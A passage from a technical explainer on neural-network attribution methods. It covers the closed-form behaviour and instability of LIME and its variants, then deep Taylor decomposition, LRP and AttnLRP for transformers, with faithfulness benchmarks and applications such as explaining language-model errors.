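In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg repeated the analysis for the weighting in Ribeiro's library, where a sample's weight depends only on how many of its bins differ from the original. For a linear model, the limit is

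βⱼ = aⱼ × (mean of the original bin − average of the other bins' means)

The result no longer depends on the bandwidth, because all the other bins in any one column have the same kernel weight, and changing the bandwidth cannot shift the average over them. The weight therefore vanished at a bandwidth of 0.53 only because the setting was simplified.

The number of bins can still make a weight zero. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the explained value is just above 0. With four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The explained value is in the third bin, so the factor is 2.5 − (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3, or about 3.33. With five bins, the value is in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, and the other four means also average 0. The factor is therefore zero, which makes the weight zero for any coefficient.

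Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with ten features, 5,000 samples and 100 runs. The weights were clearly nonzero with four bins, and all ten were close to zero with five. Someone who saw only the five-bin explanation would conclude that the model used none of its inputs.

Even with four bins, the weight depends on which bin the value falls in. In the same example, the factor is −3.33 just below zero, 3.33 just above it and 10 in the top bin, although the model's slope is constant. LIME's weight for a tabular feature is more like gradient times input than the gradient alone, because it compares the feature's current bin with the other bins.

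Two inputs in the same box also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this for a model trained on wine data by explaining other points from the same box. Explanations can therefore be stable within a box and change abruptly at its edge. Using more bins makes the boxes smaller, but the explanations then refer to narrower ranges.

For nonlinear models, the bandwidth can change the sign of a weight, as it did for one feature in a kernel regression on the wine data. As the bandwidth grows very wide, a feature's weight for any bounded model approaches the average output with the feature in its original bin minus the average output with it in another bin. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide bandwidths, because narrow ones push every weight towards zero, and they consider the default satisfactory.

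Their analysis also shows that features the model ignores get a weight of zero in the limit, and that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. LIME's weights for a random forest are therefore the average of the weights for its trees.

### Images

Garreau and Mardaoui derived the corresponding results for images. With a very wide bandwidth, a superpixel's weight is the average output with that superpixel visible minus the average with it hidden, where the other superpixels are shown or hidden at random.

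For a model that is linear in the pixels, the result holds at any bandwidth:

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ(ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ)

The sum runs over the pixels u in the patch, where λᵤ is the pixel's coefficient, ξᵤ is its value, and ξ̄ᵤ is its value when LIME hides the patch. With the default fill, which is the patch's average colour, the differences ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ sum to zero. A patch whose pixels all have the same coefficient therefore gets a weight of zero, even if its colour is not uniform. This would not happen with a black fill.

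Garreau and Mardaoui also analysed a detector that outputs 1 only when every pixel of a certain shape is lit. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1. If the shape extends over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ in the wide-bandwidth limit with a black fill. Two superpixels therefore get 0.5 each, as in the AND example, while four get 0.125 each, so the four weights add up to only half of the output. The weight does not depend on how much of the shape a superpixel contains.

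One can approximate an image network, which is nonlinear, with a linear function that has the network's average slopes along the straight line from the filled-in image to the original. Putting these slopes into the formula gives the integrated gradients summed over each superpixel, with the filled-in image as the baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five highest-scoring superpixels from LIME with the five from integrated gradients. They used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and 1,000 larger photographs from the ImageNet challenge. The overlap below is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

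| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| VGG-style, 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| VGG-style, 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet challenge | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet challenge | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet challenge | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means that the methods typically share two or three of their five superpixels. Random choice would give an overlap of about 0.05, so the agreement is well above chance, but it is too weak to treat the methods as interchangeable for large networks. The larger networks also received larger images, so depth alone may not explain the drop.

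Where the approximation is good, it requires only 20 gradient evaluations, compared with LIME's 1,000 queries. It fails completely for random forests, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Text

For text, Mardaoui and Garreau studied models that use TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the whole collection, and the values are scaled so that their squares sum to 1. If a linear model gives a word the coefficient λ and the word's TF-IDF value is φ, LIME's weight for the word is approximately 1.36·λ·φ. The factor is greater than 1 because when LIME deletes some words, the scaling raises the values of the remaining ones.

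The formula is again gradient times input, up to a constant. Its derivation assumes a very wide bandwidth, but it also matched 100 runs of LIME at the default bandwidth on a text with 29 distinct words.

More generally, a word's weight in the wide-bandwidth limit is proportional to the average output when the word is present minus the same average for the other words in the text. Mardaoui and Garreau also considered a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave large weights to these three words and almost no weight to the other 32 distinct words in the review. "Food", at the root of the tree, got the largest weight.

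The default bandwidth is a less safe choice for text than for tables. In one example, the weight of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which is close to the default of 0.25. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

TF-IDF ignores word order, while a language model takes it into account. The weights can still be described as differences between average outputs for a language model, because that description depends only on how LIME deletes words, but the factor of 1.36 no longer applies.

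### Variation between runs

The closed-form results describe what LIME would return with unlimited samples. With a limited number, two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations, and *Green LIME* (2025) calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but other seeds could still give different explanations.

For images, the variation can be fairly small. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten explanations for each of 100 images, keeping the superpixels the same, and compared the rankings of the ten most important superpixels. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure excludes any variation from dividing the image into different superpixels.

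*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested LIME on models that make predictions from sequences of events. LIME was less stable on data sets with longer average sequences. The rank correlation between average length and stability was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, so LIME's stability depends on the model as well as on the length.

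Theory supports this but gives little practical guidance. In the proofs, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels for images, and the ninth power of the number of distinct words for text. For 100 superpixels, the seventh power alone is 100 trillion, while the library draws 1,000 samples by default. The agreement between actual runs suggests that far fewer samples are enough in practice than the proofs require.

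A user can measure the variation by repeating the explanation. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency as the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs. A few runs may be enough, because *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability scores for LIME depended little on the number of runs, although on one data set five runs made the features look better separated than they were.

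Drawing more samples reduces the variation, but every sample requires another query to the network. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys many other remedies, which change how LIME samples or fits. DLIME groups the training data into clusters and fits the surrogate to real examples near the input, which removes the random draws but requires access to the data. BayLIME uses a Bayesian regression that can include prior knowledge about the features. *Green LIME* uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose its samples rather than drawing them at random.

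LIME can also give two similar inputs very different explanations. To address this, Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues proposed LINEX in *Locally Invariant Explanations*. LINEX resamples LIME's neighbourhood twice and fits a linear model to each sample, with a limit on the size of the weights. Each fit takes the other's current weights into account, and LINEX adds the two sets of weights at the end. The researchers proved that, if the samples' features are independent, a feature gets a weight of zero when separate fits would give it weights of opposite sign. If the signs agree, it gets the smaller of the two weights.

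On a data set of iris flowers, the average difference between the explanations of neighbouring flowers was 0.319 with LIME and 0.044 with LINEX. The surrogate's average error at the explained flower was almost the same, 0.015 for LIME and 0.013 for LINEX. But caution can also increase the error. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, LINEX had an average error of 0.100, compared with 0.001 for a rival method that used the same kind of samples.

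### Neighbourhoods of the wrong size

Narrowing the kernel to make an explanation more local can leave LIME with almost nothing to fit. LIME draws its samples before weighting them, so a small bandwidth gives nearly all of them negligible weight. For an image with half its patches hidden, the sample's weight falls from 0.50 at the default bandwidth to about 0.00000004 at a bandwidth of 0.05. The ridge penalty, which hardly matters at the default settings, can then outweigh the fitting error and pull all the explanation's weights close to zero. *GLIME* (2023) identifies this imbalance as a cause of instability too.

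In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) observed the collapse with a random forest trained on wine data. At a bandwidth of 0.1, every weight was zero. At 0.75 and 100, the weights were not zero, but the two bandwidths gave different feature rankings.

Both papers recommend drawing samples near the input. One version of *GLIME* still switches features on and off, but builds the kernel into the sampling and weights all the samples equally. It needs far fewer samples than LIME for a stable result. s-LIME, by Gaudel and colleagues, allows features to be partly on. For example, it might blend a superpixel with 5% black instead of removing it. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the weights approach the gradient with respect to these features instead of going to zero.

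Gaudel and colleagues compared the fit scores (R²) of the two methods, each at the bandwidth that gave it the best average score:

| Model | Data | LIME | s-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | Compas (criminal records) | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| ResNet | FordA (time series) | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| VGG16 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | Compas (criminal records) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

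These scores somewhat overstate the improvement, because each method is scored on its own samples and a smooth function is easier to fit in a smaller neighbourhood. A more convincing test used a logistic regression on the Compas data, where the features the model used were known. s-LIME found all of them, while LIME found 52% on average.

The gain disappears for tree-based models, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere and a very local explanation is therefore empty. Nor does s-LIME work for text, since a word cannot be partly present. (An unrelated variant that estimates how many samples LIME needs is also called S-LIME.)

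The best bandwidth can vary between predictions. For three predictions of a ResNet on another set of time series, s-LIME fitted best at bandwidths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. OptiLIME, a variant of LIME, chooses the bandwidth automatically, balancing quality of fit against stability.

The recommended wide bandwidth makes LIME's weights steadier and easier to interpret, but less local. *GLIME* reports that LIME's samples are often far from the input, so the surrogate may describe the model's overall behaviour instead of its behaviour near that input. *Regional Explanations* (2026) tested LIME on a model that follows different rules in different regions, and LIME had trouble identifying the features that mattered locally.

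### Unrealistic samples

Many of LIME's samples are unlike anything in the training data, and the network's outputs for them may have little to do with how it handles real inputs.

One remedy is to generate more realistic samples. MeLIME does this with a model of the data, such as an autoencoder, a network trained to compress examples and reconstruct them. Dhurandhar and colleagues measured the average absolute gap between the surrogate's output and the network's at the explained input. The gap was 0.191 for LIME and 0.100 for MeLIME on CIFAR-10 images, and 0.079 for LIME and 0.029 for MeLIME on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. For the images, the two methods apparently did not use the same features, so more realistic samples may explain only part of the difference. Suitable generators are also not always available. Dhurandhar and colleagues left generators out for a data set of medical expenses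 because the generators handled its categorical columns badly.

For photographs, a more direct remedy is to fill each hidden patch with plausible content, as *Inpainting Insights* does with a method called LILI. The added realism slightly reduces consistency. Agreement between runs was 0.852, compared with 0.889 for ordinary LIME and 0.723 for LIME-G, an earlier method that also generates the missing content.

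Accidental errors are not the only concern, since a model can also be made to look harmless to LIME when it is not.

### Choosing among the variants

Knab and colleagues list 48 variants of LIME and sort them by the problem they address: locality, fidelity to the network, interpretability, stability or efficiency. Twenty of the 48 address stability, alone or with another problem. One variant for text reduces the number of samples by using a model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model connects different words.

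It is hard to say which variant is best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the variants, and many of the papers compare their method only with the original LIME. When a paper includes another variant, it is often S-LIME (the one that estimates sample sizes) or BayLIME, because their code is available. Beating the original LIME is therefore weak evidence for a new variant, particularly when its authors chose the measure of success.

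## How deep Taylor decomposition passes relevance backwards

LIME needs only a network's outputs, but deep Taylor decomposition also needs the network's weights and activations. Deep Taylor decomposition takes one forward pass and one backward pass, with no altered samples.

### Taylor decomposition at a root point

Montavon and colleagues start with a function f that measures how strongly an image shows some object and is zero if the object is absent. They expand f around a root point a, where f(a) = 0, and use the first-order terms as scores:

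Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(a) · (xᵢ − aᵢ)

For a photograph x of a building, a good root point a would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference x − a is then zero outside the building, so the trees and sky get scores of zero. A root point that changed the whole picture could give the sky a large score. The root point should therefore be close to x, ideally the nearest one.

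The scores should be conservative, meaning that they add up to f(x) for every input, and positive, meaning that none is ever below zero. Positivity assumes that nothing in the image is evidence against the object being present. Together, the two properties force every score to zero when f(x) = 0. Different methods can satisfy both, including dividing the output equally among all pixels and giving all of it to the first pixel.

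Finding the nearest root of a whole network means minimising the distance to x over all inputs at which f is zero. This is slow because each step of the search requires the network's output and gradient. The problem is also generally not convex, so the search may not find the nearest root.

Even with a good root, the scores may not add up to the output, because Montavon and colleagues keep "only the first-order terms" for simplicity.

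Sensitivity analysis is an alternative that takes less computation. It scores each pixel by its squared derivative at x, which amounts to expanding f around a point a that is very close to x. Almost all of the output then stays in the constant term f(a), which is not attributed to any pixel.

### One neuron

Root points are much easier to find for a single ReLU neuron. Suppose that the relevance to be divided is the neuron's own output:

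R = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Montavon and colleagues require the bias b to be zero or negative. The output is then zero when all inputs are zero, so at least one root exists. Their derivation has four steps:

1. If R = 0, the input is already a root and there is nothing to divide.
2. Otherwise, choose a search direction v and move from x along the line x + t·v.
3. Find the point where the neuron switches off. The weighted sum starts at R and changes by Σvₖwₖ per unit of t, so it reaches zero at t = −R/Σvₖwₖ.
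4. Multiply the change in each input, xᵢ − aᵢ = R·vᵢ/Σvₖwₖ, by its slope wᵢ.

The result is a general propagation rule:

Rᵢ = (vᵢwᵢ / Σvₖwₖ) · R

The root lies on the boundary where the neuron becomes active. The derivative jumps from zero to wᵢ there, and the derivation uses wᵢ, the slope on the active side. The neuron is linear between x and the root, so the expansion has no higher-order terms, and the scores add up to R for any search direction that leads to a root. The direction only determines how R is divided among the inputs.

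### The w², z⁺ and zᴮ rules

A root point should be an input that could actually occur. A neuron that receives the outputs of other ReLU neurons never has negative inputs, and a pixel cannot be darker than black. Montavon and colleagues therefore choose a different search direction for each input domain. In the table, wᵢ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and wᵢ⁻ is the weight if negative and zero otherwise. Each input's score is its entry in the last column, divided by the sum of these entries over all inputs and multiplied by R.

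| Rule | Input domain | Search direction vᵢ | Share of input i |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | Any real numbers | wᵢ | wᵢ² |
| z⁺ | Zero or positive | xᵢ if wᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | xᵢwᵢ⁺ |
| zᴮ | Between lᵢ and hᵢ | xᵢ − lᵢ if wᵢ > 0, xᵢ − hᵢ if wᵢ < 0 | xᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − hᵢwᵢ⁻ |

The w² rule follows the steepest slope to the nearest root. The z⁺ rule shrinks inputs with positive weights towards zero and leaves the others unchanged. The zᴮ rule is for pixels whose values range from lᵢ ≤ 0 to hᵢ ≥ 0. It moves pixels with positive weights towards lᵢ and those with negative weights towards hᵢ. The nearest root in a restricted domain can be hard to find, so the z⁺ and zᴮ rules instead use the nearest root along the line each one searches.

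No share in the last column is ever negative, so all three rules are positive as well as conservative.

Three small neurons with the input (1, 1) show how the rules differ:

| Neuron | Output | Root (w²) | Scores (w²) | Root (z⁺) | Scores (z⁺) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 3 | (0.1, 0.7) | 2.7 and 0.3 | (0.25, 0.25) | 2.25 and 0.75 |
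| max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) | 1 | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.5, 1) | 1 and 0 |

The first neuron computes AND. Both rules give each input half of the output, as LIME did with equally weighted samples.

For the second neuron, the w² rule divides the output of 3 in the ratio of the squared weights, 9 to 1. The z⁺ rule divides it in the ratio of the weighted inputs, 3 to 1. Both sets of scores are conservative and positive, so those properties can't be used to choose between the rules.

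The third neuron has a negative weight on its second input, which lowers the output from 2 to 1. The w² rule still gives that input a positive score of 0.2, because raising the input further would help to switch the neuron off. The z⁺ rule gives it zero, and no positive rule can show that the input lowered the output.

The zᴮ rule can assign relevance to a black pixel. If a neuron has a negative weight for that pixel, a white pixel would have lowered its output, so the black pixel kept the output higher. This is useful for recognising digits, where the empty space inside a 0 matters as much as the stroke.

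### From one layer to many

The simplest network in the 2015 paper adds up the outputs of a layer of ReLU neurons. ReLU outputs cannot be negative, so their sum is zero only when all of them are zero. Deep Taylor decomposition uses that point as the root of the Taylor expansion, which makes each neuron's relevance equal to its output. It then divides each neuron's relevance among the inputs and adds up the shares for each input.

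If the network consists of the first two neurons in the table, its output at (1, 1) is 1 + 3 = 4. With the z⁺ rule, the first input gets 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75 and the second gets 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. The neurons have different root points, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), so the final scores are not relative to any single reference input.

In a deeper network, the relevance of a neuron in the middle also depends on the layers above it. To expand that relevance, we must express it as a function of the activations below. Montavon and colleagues call this function a relevance model and propose two kinds.

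The min-max model is a small network that learns to predict the relevance. It has the same form as the one-layer network, so the same rules apply to it:

R̂ = Σⱼ max(0, Σᵢ xᵢvᵢⱼ + aⱼ)

Here the v's are learned weights, and each aⱼ is a bias of at most zero that depends on the relevance in the layer above. If no higher-level feature matches what unit j detects, the bias keeps that unit switched off. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true relevance. The resulting scores are conservative only up to the prediction error, and explaining each network requires extra training.

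The training-free model avoids this cost. If the layer above used the z⁺ rule, the relevance of neuron k is

Rₖ = xₖ · dₖ, where dₖ = Σₗ wₖₗ⁺Rₗ / Σₘ xₘwₘₗ⁺

The index l runs over the neurons above, and m runs over all the neurons in k's own layer. Relevance is the neuron's activation times a factor dₖ. Montavon and colleagues argue that this factor depends mainly on the relevance higher up and only weakly on the activations below, so they treat it as a constant. If the network pools several neurons into one, a second near-constant factor appears. Multiplying a ReLU neuron by a positive constant doesn't change its roots or the share of relevance each input receives, so the one-neuron rules apply again. One can repeat this down to the input, using the z⁺ rule in every layer except the first, which can use w² or zᴮ.

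The factor is not exactly constant. Take an upper neuron max(0, 2h₁ + h₂ − 1) with h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1. It outputs 6, and the z⁺ rule gives h₁ a relevance of 5.14, which is 1.71 times its activation. If both activations halve, the factor drops to 1.43. Later critics dispute whether such changes are small enough to ignore.

### The 2015 experiments

Montavon and colleagues first tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. The network had to output 100 if an image contained a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. In the positive images, the other digit was a distractor from 4 to 9, so a useful heatmap should highlight only one half of the picture. Because the target for these images was always 100, they all had about the same amount of relevance to distribute.

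The first network had a single layer of 400 hidden neurons. All the methods placed most of the relevance on the correct digit, but the quality of the heatmaps varied:

| Method | Heatmaps | Do the scores add up to the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Uneven, with much relevance at the empty border | No |
| Taylor decomposition at the nearest root | Selective but incomplete | No, a large part is lost |
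| Deep Taylor, w² rule | Blurred and slightly misaligned | Yes |
| Deep Taylor, zᴮ rule | Blurred but complete and well aligned | Yes |

For the nearest-root method, the researchers accepted any point where the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value.

The advantage of deep Taylor decomposition grew with network depth. On a network with two hidden layers, sensitivity analysis and plain Taylor decomposition produced noisy and incomplete heatmaps, while both relevance models produced heatmaps similar to those for the shallow network. The training-free model was fully conservative and the trained one nearly so. Their heatmaps looked equally good, so the extra training brought no visible benefit.

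The training-free version also worked on two large image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, trained on photographs from the ImageNet challenge. The researchers used the zᴮ rule in the first layer and the z⁺ rule above it. These networks have some positive biases, which the theory does not allow, so the researchers treated those biases as extra neurons that absorb relevance. They skipped the normalisation layers in the backward pass.

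The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matches and the wheels of a motorcycle. In pictures with two frogs or two stupas, they highlighted both objects. The method worked less well on overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour and on a scooter in a busy street, where it assigned a lot of relevance to the background. GoogleNet, the more accurate classifier, produced better heatmaps.

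The evidence that the heatmaps show what the networks use is limited, because the researchers judged a handful of photographs by eye and did not check whether removing the highlighted pixels changed the output. Conservation and positivity follow from the rules, so confirming them in the digit experiments mainly verifies the implementation. The comparison with plain Taylor decomposition is more informative, since that method did not conserve relevance on the same networks.

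### The connection to layer-wise relevance propagation

The z⁺ rule already existed as a special case of LRP. Bach and colleagues had proposed the αβ-rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. With zᵢ = xᵢwᵢ, and leaving out the bias, it is

Rᵢ = (α · zᵢ⁺/Σzₖ⁺ − β · zᵢ⁻/Σzₖ⁻) · R

where α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule. The ε-rule, also from the LRP paper, divides relevance in proportion to zᵢ and adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Without ε and the bias, it corresponds to searching for a root on the straight line from the input to zero. This rule can produce negative scores, such as 2 and −1 for max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1).

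The Taylor derivation replaced a free choice of α and β with a choice based on the input domain. Montavon and colleagues found that this made the heatmaps more uniform across networks. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse heatmaps on GoogleNet and a lot of negative relevance on the digits. With well-chosen parameters, however, LRP produced sharper heatmaps than deep Taylor decomposition and put less relevance on irrelevant areas, which the researchers could not explain.

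A later LRP rule, the γ-rule, lies between these options. As Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues explain in *AttnLRP* (2024), it gives extra weight to the contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's total. For a neuron with a positive total, the formula is

Rᵢ = (zᵢ + γzᵢ⁺) / Σ(zₖ + γzₖ⁺) · R

For the neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), the scores for x₁ and x₂ are 2 and −1 when γ = 0, 1.33 and −0.33 when γ = 1, and close to 1 and 0 when γ is very large. Raising γ makes heatmaps less noisy but suppresses evidence against the output. Using γ also brings back a parameter that users have to tune.

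### Rules for transformers

Most language models are transformers, which contain operations that the 2015 rules do not cover. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares each query with all the keys and uses the softmax function to convert the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer's output for a token is the weighted average of the values.

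In a transformer's attention layer, the attention weights and the values both depend on the input, so the layer multiplies two varying quantities, whereas an ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Transformers also have normalisation layers, which divide the activations by a measure of their spread.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation as constants. Relevance then passes only through the values, not through the queries and keys that determined where the model attended.

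AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, extends the backward pass to the queries and keys:

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight times value | All relevance goes to the value | Half goes to each factor |
| Softmax | No relevance passes through | First-order expansion at the actual input |
| Normalisation | Relevance passes through unchanged | Relevance passes through unchanged |

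Achtibat and colleagues derive these rules from deep Taylor decomposition, but they no longer search for root points. For softmax, they expand the function at the current input, as gradient times input does. If uᵢ is the relevance arriving at output sᵢ, the input xᵢ receives

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (uᵢ − sᵢ · Σuⱼ)

For example, softmax turns inputs of 2 and 0 into outputs of 0.88 and 0.12. If one unit of relevance arrives at the first output, the first input gets 2 · (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets nothing. The remaining 0.76 goes to a bias term and never reaches the input tokens. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that softmax returns equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs cannot account for the whole output.

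Forcing the scores to add up can be worse, because it can make them extremely large. Splitting the bias term equally among the inputs may give relevance to an input of zero, and the next step back then divides by a number close to zero. On one passage about Mount Everest, this made scores for the language model Llama 2 range from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4.

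Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors has a different weakness, which is that the scores depend on the order of multiplication. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* with the function x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), whose value is 24. The scores are 6, 6 and 12 if a network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). The function is the same, and setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases. A rule that treated all three factors as one product would give each of them 8.

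To test this on trained networks, You et al. built two simplified attention networks with the same weights and outputs but a different order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores. Softmax prevents such reordering in a standard transformer, and these networks left it out, so the result does not show how large the effect is in practice.

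Transformers also need information about token order, which they get from a positional encoding. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods do not account for this encoding, which violates conservation and loses the relevance of a token's position.

### Measured faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if its scores reflect what the model uses. Achtibat and colleagues tested this by replacing features with zeros, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. If the scores are faithful, the output should drop quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table gives the area between the two output curves, so higher numbers are better.

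| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

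KernelSHAP is a version of LIME with different sample weights. It was too expensive to run on the language model.

AttnLRP has the highest score in every column, but not always because of its attention rules. On images, most of the gain over the original CP-LRP comes from the γ-rule, which raises CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. The new rules matter more in the language models. In Mixtral 8x7B, which routes each token to a few of several subnetworks, the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer to a question 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. Replacing CP-LRP's rules in the attention layers alone raised its figure to 70%, and the rest of the gain came from other layers.

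This test shares a weakness with LIME's samples, because a text with many zeroed tokens is unlike anything the model saw in training. You et al. compared the scores with a simpler reference, the change in output when a single token is removed. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, although AttnLRP did slightly better when many tokens were removed in sequence. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on whether the effect of removing one token or many matters more. Both did better than integrated gradients, whose correlation was close to zero.

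Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested the scores without removing any tokens. They used sentences in which the model must choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, and checked whether the scores pointed to the verb's subject. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit is another method that divides the output among the tokens.

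| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, but ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2, and the plain gradient matched AttnLRP on BERT. Arras and colleagues could not explain the differences between model families. Their test also assumes that a model uses the subject whenever it picks the right verb form, but it could be relying on other cues.

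Recent work outside language mostly favours LRP. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) masked genes in order of relevance and found LRP the most faithful method on every architecture tested. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) ran a similar test on transformers that classify brain recordings. LRP scores for individual recordings did best by a large margin, while heatmaps that averaged gradient times input over many recordings were barely better than random ones.

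### Cost

LRP takes about as long as one forward and backward pass, regardless of the number of input features. Methods that remove one token at a time need a forward pass for each token. The backward pass requires more memory, however, because it reuses the activations from the forward pass. Recomputing some of them makes memory grow with roughly the square root of the number of layers, but requires a second forward pass. Even then, Achtibat and colleagues could not fit a 70-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-token input on four 40-gigabyte GPUs, although the slower removal methods did fit.

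Early software implemented a separate backward rule for every type of layer. Arras and colleagues showed that one can instead rewrite a few operations so that their outputs stay the same but their gradients change. Ordinary gradient times input then returns the LRP or AttnLRP scores. For AttnLRP, this method was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the earlier software on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules more generally, to the graph of elementary operations that deep learning software records for computing gradients, so no one has to write new rules for each model.

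### Current uses

The backward pass assigns relevance to every neuron on its way to the input, which LIME cannot do. Achtibat and colleagues used this to find a neuron in Phi-1.5, a small language model, that responds to texts about cold places. This neuron received a high relevance score when the model completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". When they switched it off and amplified a neuron related to sweets, the model continued with the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This confirms that the two neurons influence the output, but one example is not a general test of the relevance scores.

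*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies relevance scores while a model is running. It uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens as part of a method for reducing false statements by models that process both images and text.

A more demanding use is explaining why a language model made a mistake. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks and located the first wrong token in each answer. They used AttnLRP to explain why the model scored that token above a correct alternative, by propagating the difference between the two scores. Input tokens with positive relevance supported the wrong token over the correct one.

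In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had negative relevance, but it didn't in this model, although it did in a larger one from the same series. Giving too little weight to a relevant token was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token, which is better evidence than the heatmaps alone.

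The researchers could analyse only the failures where replacing a single token corrected the answer. These made up between 17% and 41% of the cases on each benchmark, about 200 in total. For instruction following, coding and tasks with software tools, two of the researchers read the heatmaps and judged that the token scores had a recognisable pattern in most of these cases.

Mathematics was harder, and Tan and colleagues could not explain many of the model's errors even after tracing how relevance moved between tokens from layer to layer. In one example, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175²⁰ and chose the digit 0 instead of 1. They suggest that explaining such a mistake may require following the calculation through individual neurons.

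## Objections to deep Taylor decomposition and the replies

The w², z⁺ and zᴮ rules never produce a negative score, so the heatmap for a deep network can be nearly independent of the later layers, including the layer that separates the classes.

### The randomisation test

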